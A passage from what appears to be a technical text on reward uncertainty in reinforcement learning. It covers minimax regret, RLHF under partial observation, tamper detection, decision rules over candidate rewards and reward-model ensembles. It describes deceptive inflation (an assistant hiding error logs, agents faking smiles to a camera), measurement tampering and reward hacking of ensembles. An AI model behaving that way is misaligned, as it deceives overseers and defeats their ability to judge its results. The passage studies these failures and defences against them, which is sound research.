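If the agent always walks right, the adversary would put the coin in cell 2 every time. The coin is then one step away, and the agent loses 0.9 on every run.

The first theorem showed how ordinary training can fail. The second guarantees that if minimax regret training produces a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, that policy's reward in deployment will also be within ε of the best possible, whatever mix of the training levels it meets there.

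The proof assumes that the agent can see which level it is in, so some policy is best in every level and has no regret whatever the adversary does. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that policy's therefore has a regret of at most ε on any mix of levels. If the agent can't see everything about the level, even the best policy may have some regret, and the guarantee is weaker by that amount.

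Real adversaries only approximate this. Abdel Sadek's team tested two. One stores levels, regularly samples new ones, and keeps those on which the agent's estimated regret is highest. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels. Both require an estimate of regret, and the team compared two. The practical estimate is the highest reward the agent has ever earned in a level minus what it earns there now. The ideal estimate replaces that highest earned reward with the best possible reward, which a separate program computes by solving the maze.

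The experiments used a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze. In one, the reward was for cheese that usually lay in the top left corner. In another, the cheese usually lay on a dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels but 10 keys and 3 chests in the distinguishing levels.

| Share of distinguishing levels | What happened |
|---|---|
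| About 10% | Ordinary training began to generalise correctly in the corner and chest mazes |
| 1% | Ordinary training sufficed in the dish maze but not in the other two; every adversary sufficed in the corner maze |
| Down to 0.001% | ACCEL with the ideal estimate remained robust in all three mazes |
| 0% | ACCEL could still succeed if its edits were able to create distinguishing levels |

As the theory predicts, the adversaries in most settings raised the share of distinguishing levels well above that in the original mix. However, each method except ACCEL with the ideal estimate had a point below which it failed. In the chest maze, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than ordinary training. When chests are scarce, the agent rarely gets a high reward by chance. Suppose the best possible reward in a level is 3 and the agent has never earned more than 1. If it still earns 1, its estimated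 regret is zero and the adversary discards a level from which the agent could have learned a lot.

All of this needs a correct reward in the levels where the intended goal and the proxy conflict. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this assumption and suggest that future work should treat the goal as uncertain in those levels. The adversary finds the levels, but the reward signal determines which goal the agent learns. If the signal came from a camera, an agent that made people happy would have high regret wherever faking a smile earned more reward, and the adversary would select those levels until the agent learned to fake smiles.

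Designers who have only a list of candidates could still use the search. They could look for levels in which the best policy for one candidate has a high regret under another. For "right end" and "coin", they would find cell 2 and not cell 4, without needing to know which reward is correct. A person would then have to say what the agent should do in that level.

### When the overseer sees only the camera

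An overseer who can see the coin can answer that question, but one who watches people through a camera cannot tell happiness from a convincing imitation. The two candidates disagree in exactly the situations where the camera image is misleading.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a person compares pieces of behaviour and a program infers the reward. Its example is an assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. The user prefers a clean log to one with errors, and so rewards the assistant for hiding a failure.

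They assume the person forms a belief about what really happened and judges by the average value under that belief. For example, an overseer might think that 90% of smiles on camera are real.

| What happens | On camera | True value | Value to the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person is happy | Smile | 1 | 0.9 |
| The person fakes happiness | Smile | 0 | 0.9 |
| The person is unhappy | No smile | 0 | 0 |

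An agent that tries to make people happy and succeeds 60% of the time earns 0.54 from this overseer. An agent that always produces a fake smile earns 0.9, so training favours the fake smile, whose true value is zero. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the policy makes the overseer overestimate its results more than the truly best policy would. They also define overjustification, which is sacrificing true reward to make a good impression. They prove that if a given situation always looks the same to the overseer, and training on this feedback yields a policy that isn't truly the best, the policy shows at least one of these failures.

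A program that knew what the overseer believed could sometimes correct for the camera, but not always. With the table above, the program learns that a smile on camera is worth 0.9 more than no smile. "Happy" implies this, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, but so does a candidate that values every smile at 0.9, real or fake. No number of comparisons between these pictures will separate the two candidates.

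Now suppose that some pictures are blurred, and the overseer thinks a blurred smile is as likely to be fake as real. A blurred smile is then worth 0.5 under "happy" but still 0.9 under "looks happy". The overseer's comparisons now show which candidate is right, even though the overseer never learns whether a smile is real. Lang and colleagues prove that in some settings the feedback determines the total reward of every run up to a constant, while in others the remaining ambiguity allows arbitrarily high regret. The favourable result depends on knowing the overseer's beliefs, which is a strong assumption about a real person.

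Without such a correction, asking where the candidates disagree most can lead the program to choose the wrong one. The program would ask about a fake smile, the overseer would label it happy, and that one wrong label would be enough for the program to keep "looks happy" with great confidence.

Designers can get around this problem by using situations where they know the truth by other means. For example, they could hire actors to smile while unhappy and label those pictures as unhappy. This distinguishes between the candidates in cases of acting, but an AI system may find ways to fool the camera that no actor would use.

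Tampering that partly fails is another source of evidence. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* describes adding a small classifier to a model that predicts several measurements. The classifier learns from trusted cases, which contain no tampering, and from cases where the measurements contradict one another, which do contain tampering. This sometimes teaches it to detect tampering even when all the measurements look good. The result is encouraging because nobody had to label a successful deception. But the method, like the best of ACE's rivals in the tampering experiment, needs an agent whose tampering sometimes partly fails.

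### Preferring the candidate that reports success less often

A simpler proposal is to choose the stricter candidate, the one that counts fewer outcomes as successes. If an agent interferes with a camera only to make bad outcomes look good, then every good outcome also looks good, so "looks good" counts at least as many successes as "is good". For example, if 60 of 100 people are happy and smile, 20 fake a smile and 20 do neither, "happy" counts 60 successes and "looks happy" counts 80. The rule correctly picks "happy" without any labels.

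Picking the candidate that reports the fewest successes works only if the proxy's errors run in one direction, so that it sometimes reports false successes but never misses real ones. Suppose that 60 people are happy and smile, 10 fake a smile, 15 are happy without smiling and 15 do neither. "Happy" reports 75 successes and "looks happy" reports 70, so the rule picks the proxy. The rule does even worse with a longer list of candidates, because it always favours the strictest one. It would choose "people are happy and wearing a hat" over "people are happy", and a candidate that never reports success over both.

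The rule also doesn't depend on what anyone intended. An agent that heads right in CoinRun will reach the right end more often than the coin, so the rule selects "coin", and it would still do so if the designers had wanted the right end. Preferring the stricter of two candidates makes sense when there is independent reason to think that one of them is a measurement someone could fake, but there is little reason to use it as a general rule.

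### Would a capable agent do this unprompted?

Some people think that any agent capable enough to worry about will work out for itself which reward function is meant. Doing science requires noticing when two hypotheses fit the evidence and designing an experiment to distinguish them. An agent that can do this should notice, on its first level with a moved coin, that its past rewards fit both "coin" and "right end". It could then try each, or ask somebody. They argue that an agent that can't do science would be too limited to improve itself, and therefore much less dangerous, unless it were exceptionally persuasive or people gave it control of weapons.

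The first half of this is plausible. A system that knows a lot about people and games could list the candidates and think of the test, probably better than most of the methods described so far. The second half is weaker, because an agent will run the test to find out what the designers meant only if it already cares what they meant. If training has left it with the goal of reaching the right-hand end of the level, it can know that the designers wanted the coin and use that fact to pursue its own goal without adopting theirs. Similarly, a salesman paid for each signed contract may know that his employer wants lasting customers and still sell to people who will cancel in a month.

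The maze experiments don't settle the question, because their agents are small networks that can't reason about rival goals. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier work that goal misgeneralisation could be more harmful in more capable agents, since they would use their abilities to pursue the wrong goal.

The argument is stronger for an agent whose designers have made it uncertain about its reward and given it a reason to resolve that uncertainty, because it would have a motive to notice rival goals as well as the ability. That motive has to come from how the designers build or train the agent, since greater ability doesn't create it.

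## Acting while more than one candidate remains

An agent may have to act before anyone knows which reward is meant. Suppose the agent is back in cell 3 of the five-cell corridor, with the coin in cell 1, and "coin" and "right end" are equally likely. It can visit both ends, so it only has to choose which to visit first. Going to the coin first earns 0.81 under "coin" and 0.531 under "right end", and going to the right end first swaps the two numbers.

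A decision rule selects a policy based on the policies' values under each candidate. Averaging picks the policy with the highest mean value over the candidates, as the prudent agent in CoinRun did. The worst-case rule, which the Lavaland robots used, picks the policy whose lowest value across the candidates is highest. A third rule picks the policy whose largest regret across the candidates is smallest. Minimax regret training applies the same idea to levels instead of candidates.

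| Policy | Under "coin" | Under "right end" | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Coin only | 0.81 | 0 | 0.405 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Coin, then right end | 0.81 | 0.531 | 0.671 | 0.531 | 0.279 |
| Right end, then coin | 0.531 | 0.81 | 0.671 | 0.531 | 0.279 |
| Choose the order at random | 0.671 | 0.671 | 0.671 | 0.671 | 0.139 |
| Ask for one step, then go | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.081 |

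If the agent can ask and will get a reliable answer, asking is best under all three rules. Otherwise, the two orders and a random choice between them are equally good under averaging, while the random choice, which halves the largest regret, is better under the other two rules. But 0.671 is only the expected value of the random choice, and in any single run the agent earns either 0.81 or 0.531.

A fourth rule takes the average value and subtracts a penalty for disagreement, usually a weight w times the variance across candidates. Either fixed order has a variance of 0.019 and the random order has none, so this rule also selects the random order. A large penalty can stop the agent from acting at all. If the agent could visit only one end, going to the coin would have an average of 0.405 and a variance of 0.164, so any w above 2.47 would make the agent stay in cell 3.

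It also matters whether a rule scores whole policies or single steps. Reaching the coin earns 1 under one candidate and 0 under the other, and so does reaching the right end, so the lower reward is 0 at both. An agent trained on the lowest reward at each step would have no reason to move, even though visiting both ends earns at least 0.531 under either candidate. Averaging doesn't have this problem, because the average of the totals equals the total of the averages. Reward models for language models usually score a complete answer at once, which avoids most of the problem.

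### Rewards on different scales

Multiplying the "right end" reward by 10 changes the decision rules' recommendations, even though the best policy for that reward is still to walk right and an expert who always acts optimally would behave exactly as before.

| Rule | Equal scales | "Right end" multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Either order | Right end first (4.32 against 3.06) |
| Worst case | Random order | Coin first (0.81 against 0.531) |
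| Worst-case regret | Random order | Right end first in 10 runs out of 11 |

Averaging the candidate reward functions gives more weight to the one with larger numbers, and the worst-case rule gives more weight to the one with smaller numbers. These differences in weight don't reflect new evidence about what the designers wanted.

The worst-case rule also depends on where zero lies on each candidate's reward scale. If every policy earned an extra 1 under "right end", averages and regrets would rank the policies as before, but the worst-case rule would always select going to the coin first, because "right end" could no longer be the worst case.

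A reward model for language learns from the difference between its scores for two answers to the same prompt, so scores of 1 and 3 fit a comparison as well as scores of 101 and 103. If one model gives the first pair and another gives the second, the lowest score always comes from the first model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds a small training penalty that pulls the two scores towards a sum of zero, which gives the models a common zero.

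A noisy expert's mistakes depend on the scale of the reward, but in the usual model, making the rewards ten times as large has exactly the same effect on behavior as making the expert ten times as reliable. The observer can therefore infer the scale only by assuming how reliable the expert is.

Another approach is to put every candidate on the same scale. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave each of its reward predictors a mean of zero and the same standard deviation before averaging them. This undoes the multiplication by 10, but it also gives more weight to rare rewards. A reward of 1 that occurs in half of all situations has a standard deviation of 0.5, while one that occurs in 1% of situations has a standard deviation of about 0.1. After rescaling, the rare reward counts about five times as much per occurrence as the common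 one.

Designers could instead rescale each candidate so that its best policy scores 1 and its worst scores 0. This assumes that the stakes are equal under every candidate, which would be a poor assumption if one candidate concerned a tidy room and the other a child's safety.

### When a question is worth its cost

Now suppose the episode ends as soon as the agent reaches either end of the corridor. It can no longer visit both, and guessing earns 0.405 on average. Asking takes one step, so it earns 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 if the answer is reliable. If the answer is right with probability q, asking earns 0.729q on average, which beats guessing when q is above 55.6%.

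In the original corridor, where a wrong first choice only causes a delay, asking beats choosing the order at random only if the answer is right more than 76.8% of the time. Asking helps more when the agent can't correct a mistake. Guessing then has an expected value of 0.405, and waiting up to six steps for a reliable answer would still be better.

The value of asking also depends on how sure the agent already is. If "coin" has a probability p above one half, going straight to the coin earns 0.81p, so a reliable answer is worth a one-step delay only when p is below 90%. An agent that is 95% sure won't ask, even if its confidence is misplaced.

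Practical systems often choose their questions by how much the candidates disagree. Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, while people compared pairs of video clips lasting one to two seconds. They trained three reward predictors on random samples of these comparisons. The program drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and showed people the pairs on which the three predictions varied most. If a fraction p of the predictors prefers the first clip, the variance is p(1 − p), so this rule favours even splits, as the DivDis score does.

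On some tasks, choosing questions on which the candidates disagreed did worse than choosing questions at random. Christiano's team called this rule a crude approximation and thought a program should ideally estimate the value of the information it would gain from each answer. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) also considers expected information gain, which is how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the reward.

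Neither measure accounts for whether the answer would change what the agent does. If the coin is in cell 4, "coin" and "right end" differ completely on the reward for reaching it. Asking would settle which of them is correct, so the information gain is as large as possible. But walking right is best under both, so asking would waste a step.

Gleave and Irving reported in 2022 that, for language models, choosing comparisons by how much an ensemble of reward models disagreed about them worked no better than choosing at random. They suspected that their reward models were too alike because all started from the same pretrained network.

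### Between the average and the worst case

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, let the designer choose how cautious an agent should be. Their method, BROIL, starts from a posterior over reward functions and finds the policy that maximises

λ × average value + (1 − λ) × average value over the worst cases.

The worst cases are a fixed share of the posterior, such as the 5% of probability under which the policy does worst. Economists call the average over these cases the conditional value at risk. The method ignores risk when λ = 1 and considers only the worst cases when λ = 0.

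Suppose "coin" has a probability of 90% in the original corridor and the worst cases are the worst 10%. Going to the coin first has an average value of 0.782 and a worst-case average of 0.531. Asking first has a value of 0.729 on both measures. An agent with λ above 0.79 goes straight to the coin, and a more cautious agent, with a lower λ, asks first.

In one experiment, a factory had to decide when to replace the parts of an ageing machine. Not replacing them was usually cheap but had a small chance of being very expensive, especially when the machine was old. Brown and colleagues sampled 2,000 possible reward functions and looked at the worst 1%. At λ = 1, the best policy never replaced anything. At λ = 0, the best policy always replaced parts in the last of four stages of ageing and sometimes did so in the two stages before. Policies for values in between had slightly lower average performance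 but did much better in the bad cases.

A second experiment shows that designers also have to decide what a cautious agent should protect. An agent saw one demonstration, in which the demonstrator stayed on the white cells of a red and white grid. The demonstration didn't cover the top right corner, where the shortest way out crossed red. With λ at 0, one version of BROIL took a shortcut through a red cell and another avoided red entirely.

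The first version measured total reward. Some sampled rewards penalized white cells too, and red cells only slightly more, so under those rewards a long detour was the greater risk. The second version measured how much worse the agent did than the demonstrator, who had visited only white cells, so the main risk came from rewards that penalized red cells heavily. Although both versions were as cautious as the method allows, the first led to a route through the red cells and the second to a route around them.

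These were small problems with known rules. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends BROIL to continuous movements and to environments whose rules the agent doesn't know, and reports that it significantly outperforms other imitation methods when demonstrations are few and ambiguous. Brown and colleagues state that BROIL does not guarantee safety. It protects only against uncertainty that the posterior contains, so a reward missing from the posterior has no influence at any λ.

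### Ensembles of reward models

For language models, the candidates are usually several reward models trained on the same comparisons. Researchers hope the models make different mistakes, so that an answer can't succeed by exploiting an error in just one. Here are some invented scores from five models.

| Answer | Scores | True value | Average | Lowest | Average − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
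| Off topic, but one model likes it | 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Good | 2.5 from each | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Padded, and every model likes it | 6 from each | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Averaging picks the off-topic answer over the good one, but the two cautious rules correct this. No rule detects the padded answer, because the models give it similar scores.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested all three rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges to label pairs of answers. They then trained ensembles of five smaller models on these labels, mostly with 44 million parameters each. The models in an ensemble differed only in the random initial weights of their output layer and the order of their training data. In a second version of the experiment, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate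 the rate at which people disagree.

They first used the ensemble to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers to a prompt. With a single reward model, searching through more answers eventually made the chosen answer worse in the judgement of the large model. The worst-case rule and the variance penalty prevented this both with and without reversed labels, while averaging failed to prevent it when labels were reversed. Final scores were up to about 30% higher than with single models when the labels were clean and up to about 75% higher when they weren't. (The percentages depend on where the large model's scale puts zero, so it is more informative that the decline disappeared.)

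Caution was less effective when training a language model on the ensemble by reinforcement learning. It reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only with a small added penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance. An ensemble of four or five reward models seemed to be enough, since the fifth added little.

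This is good evidence that ensembles can filter out random errors. But the labels were reversed at random, so they didn't favour any particular feature, such as length. Human labellers who all preferred longer answers would give every member of the ensemble the same bias.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein's team trained ensembles of reward models on real human comparisons and varied how much the members of an ensemble had in common. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then trained each of them five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. Each ensemble contained five of these reward models, either with five different pretrainings or with the same one.

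On familiar data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For the largest models on a summarisation task, accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time.

The team measured how often a larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to one from the original language model.

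| What chose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| A single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five models with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models with different pretrainings | 90.0% |

These figures are for averaging, which was usually as good as any other rule. Cautious rules did slightly better only for smaller models on this task. Coste's models were also small and often trained on noisy labels, so the two papers may not conflict much. Caution seems to help when the ensemble members make large, unrelated errors. The judge in the table was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles. Scores from a second judge, which wasn't trained on those comparisons, showed more over-optimisation during reinforcement learning.

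Training with the ensemble still exaggerated some features of the model's output. On a task that rewarded helpful answers, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human comparisons were lists. After training, roughly half of the model's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and included much longer passages copied from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers, which leaves less to get wrong.

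Ensembles did not prevent any of this, because their members all gave these habits high scores. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that disagreement between reward models helps identify answers that are hard to classify, but not answers far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate wrongly in the same way. Reinforcement learning moves a language model towards answers far from the training data whenever they score well.

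Later work has mostly reduced the computation and storage that ensembles need, or looked for better ways to use the disagreement among their members. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles whose members share one network and differ only in their output layers or in small added sets of weights. It also describes methods that average the weights of several models into one. The added weights worked better against over-optimisation than separate output layers did. Duan and colleagues replace the ensemble with a single Bayesian reward model, partly to avoid training and storing several large models.

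Averaging the judgements of models from different developers can still give an unreliable reward, even though their errors would seem likely to vary more. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which four language models from four developers judged solutions to school mathematics problems, and their average judgement served as the reward. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the average judgement kept rising.

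There is also a proof in favour of ensembles. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that if a learned reward is close enough to the true one, improvements under the first carry over to the second, and derives how fast averaging several reward models brings the learned reward closer. How close it can get depends on how much the errors have in common. If each model's error has a variance of 1 and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of k models has an error variance of

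ρ + (1 − ρ)/k.

With a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance to 0.6 times that of a single model, and averaging a hundred reduces it only to 0.505 times. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the general point that when judges are correlated, the information they provide grows more slowly than the number of votes.

Measuring the correlation between pairs of judges isn't enough to rule out a shared failure, according to another 2026 result that this paper cites. For example, if three judges are each wrong half the time and no two judges' errors are correlated, all three might be wrong together in a quarter of cases or never.

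### Spreading several attempts over the candidates

Caution is one response to uncertainty about the reward. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, propose another, which is to have the agent produce varied behaviour so that some of it suits each candidate. Their method, ROSA, draws n attempts Y₁ to Yₙ from the policy and a reward function R from the distribution over candidates, then maximises the average of

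max(R(Y₁), …, R(Yₙ)).

Only the highest-scoring attempt counts under each candidate. In the corridor that ends at either side, two attempts that both go to the coin have an average best score of 0.405. If each attempt picks an end at random, there is a 75% chance that at least one reaches a given candidate's goal, and the average rises to 0.608. The designer can control the mixture by setting the candidates' probabilities. If "coin" has a probability of 90%, the best policy goes to the coin 90% of the time with two attempts and 75% of the time with three.

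Averaging the candidate rewards can leave nothing to learn from. In one experiment with ROSA, a small network had to produce numbers under two equally likely rewards, one the exact negative of the other. The average reward was therefore zero for every output, and the network learned nothing from ordinary training. With ROSA, it learned to produce some outputs that score well under the first reward and some that score well under the second.

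A larger experiment compared ROSA with pessimistic ensembles. A language model with 2 billion parameters learned to solve mathematics problems using rewards from eight judges, each of which gave a reward of 1 for its own target answer. Six, three or one of the judges had the right target, and the model wasn't told which. GX-Chen and colleagues report that ROSA was more robust to wrong judges than using the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus the standard deviation. The model trained with ROSA also solved more problems from a 2025 mathematics competition when it had several attempts at each.

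Arithmetic suggests why pessimism did badly here. If one judge has the wrong target, no answer can satisfy all eight, so the lowest score is always 0 and the model has nothing to learn from. If three judges are right, the correct answer has an average of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.484, so its average minus its standard deviation is −0.109. An answer that no judge accepts scores 0, so this pessimistic rule ranks it above the correct one.

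ROSA is most useful when somebody can look at several attempts and keep the best. In the corridor that ends at either side, an agent that acts only once earns 0.405 on average, however it mixes its choices. Taking the maximum also hides bad attempts. If one of two attempts scores 1 and the other scores −100 because it causes damage, the maximum is still 1. That may be acceptable for proofs that somebody will check, but it would be dangerous for actions with immediate effects.

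### When caution prevents harm

The safety argument for keeping several candidates is that a cautious agent will avoid anything that might be harmful under the intended reward, but whether it does so depends on which candidates it considers. Suppose a vase in cell 2 breaks if the agent walks over it, and the designers count a broken vase as −1. Going straight to the coin is then worth −0.9 + 0.81 = −0.09 to them. But neither "coin" nor "right end" depends on the vase, so an agent that considers only these two will break it under any of the decision rules.

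If "coin, but don't break the vase" is added to the candidates, the worst-case agent no longer enters cell 2, because doing so has a negative value under that candidate. This works without anyone having to identify the correct candidate, which is an advantage over picking a single reward. But if the list also contains a candidate that penalises entering cell 4, the agent stays where it is, because moving in either direction leads to a loss under some candidate.

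The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that at least one will give a harmless action a very low score. If each candidate has an independent 1% chance of doing so for a given action, the chance that none of them does is 37% with 100 candidates and almost zero with 1,000. Staying still may not be safe either. Brown and colleagues mention a self-driving car so cautious that it never merges onto a busy motorway. A car that stops in the middle of one would be worse.

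Under a compromise such as BROIL, one candidate that scores an action badly does not automatically rule it out. Suppose an action is worth 1 under 99 equally likely candidates and −10 under the hundredth, while doing nothing is worth 0 under all of them. The action's average is 0.89, and its average over the worst 5% is −1.2. BROIL chooses the action if λ, the weight on the overall average, is above 0.57. If the hundredth candidate is the intended reward, the action causes harm, so the designer has to decide how much weight to give that possibility.

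A designer can also consider a wider set of rewards than a handful of trained models provides. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains policies against all plausible rewards sufficiently correlated with the true one. This set may include an objection that no trained model has learned. A strict correlation requirement could still exclude the important candidate, and a loose one could admit so many objections that the agent does very little.

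Disagreement can also guide a search for errors. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) describes a 2025 method, Adv-RM, that trains a language model to produce answers on which two reward models disagree while one of them gives a high score. The paper's own method trains two language models against each other, which moves the main one away from answers on which the ensemble is easy to exploit. Both methods look for weaknesses that show up as disagreement, so they will probably miss a padded answer that every reward model scores highly. A system that asks people only about disagreements would never ask about such an answer either. Eisenstein's team found shared errors by examining the trained models' answers and comparing them with the human data.
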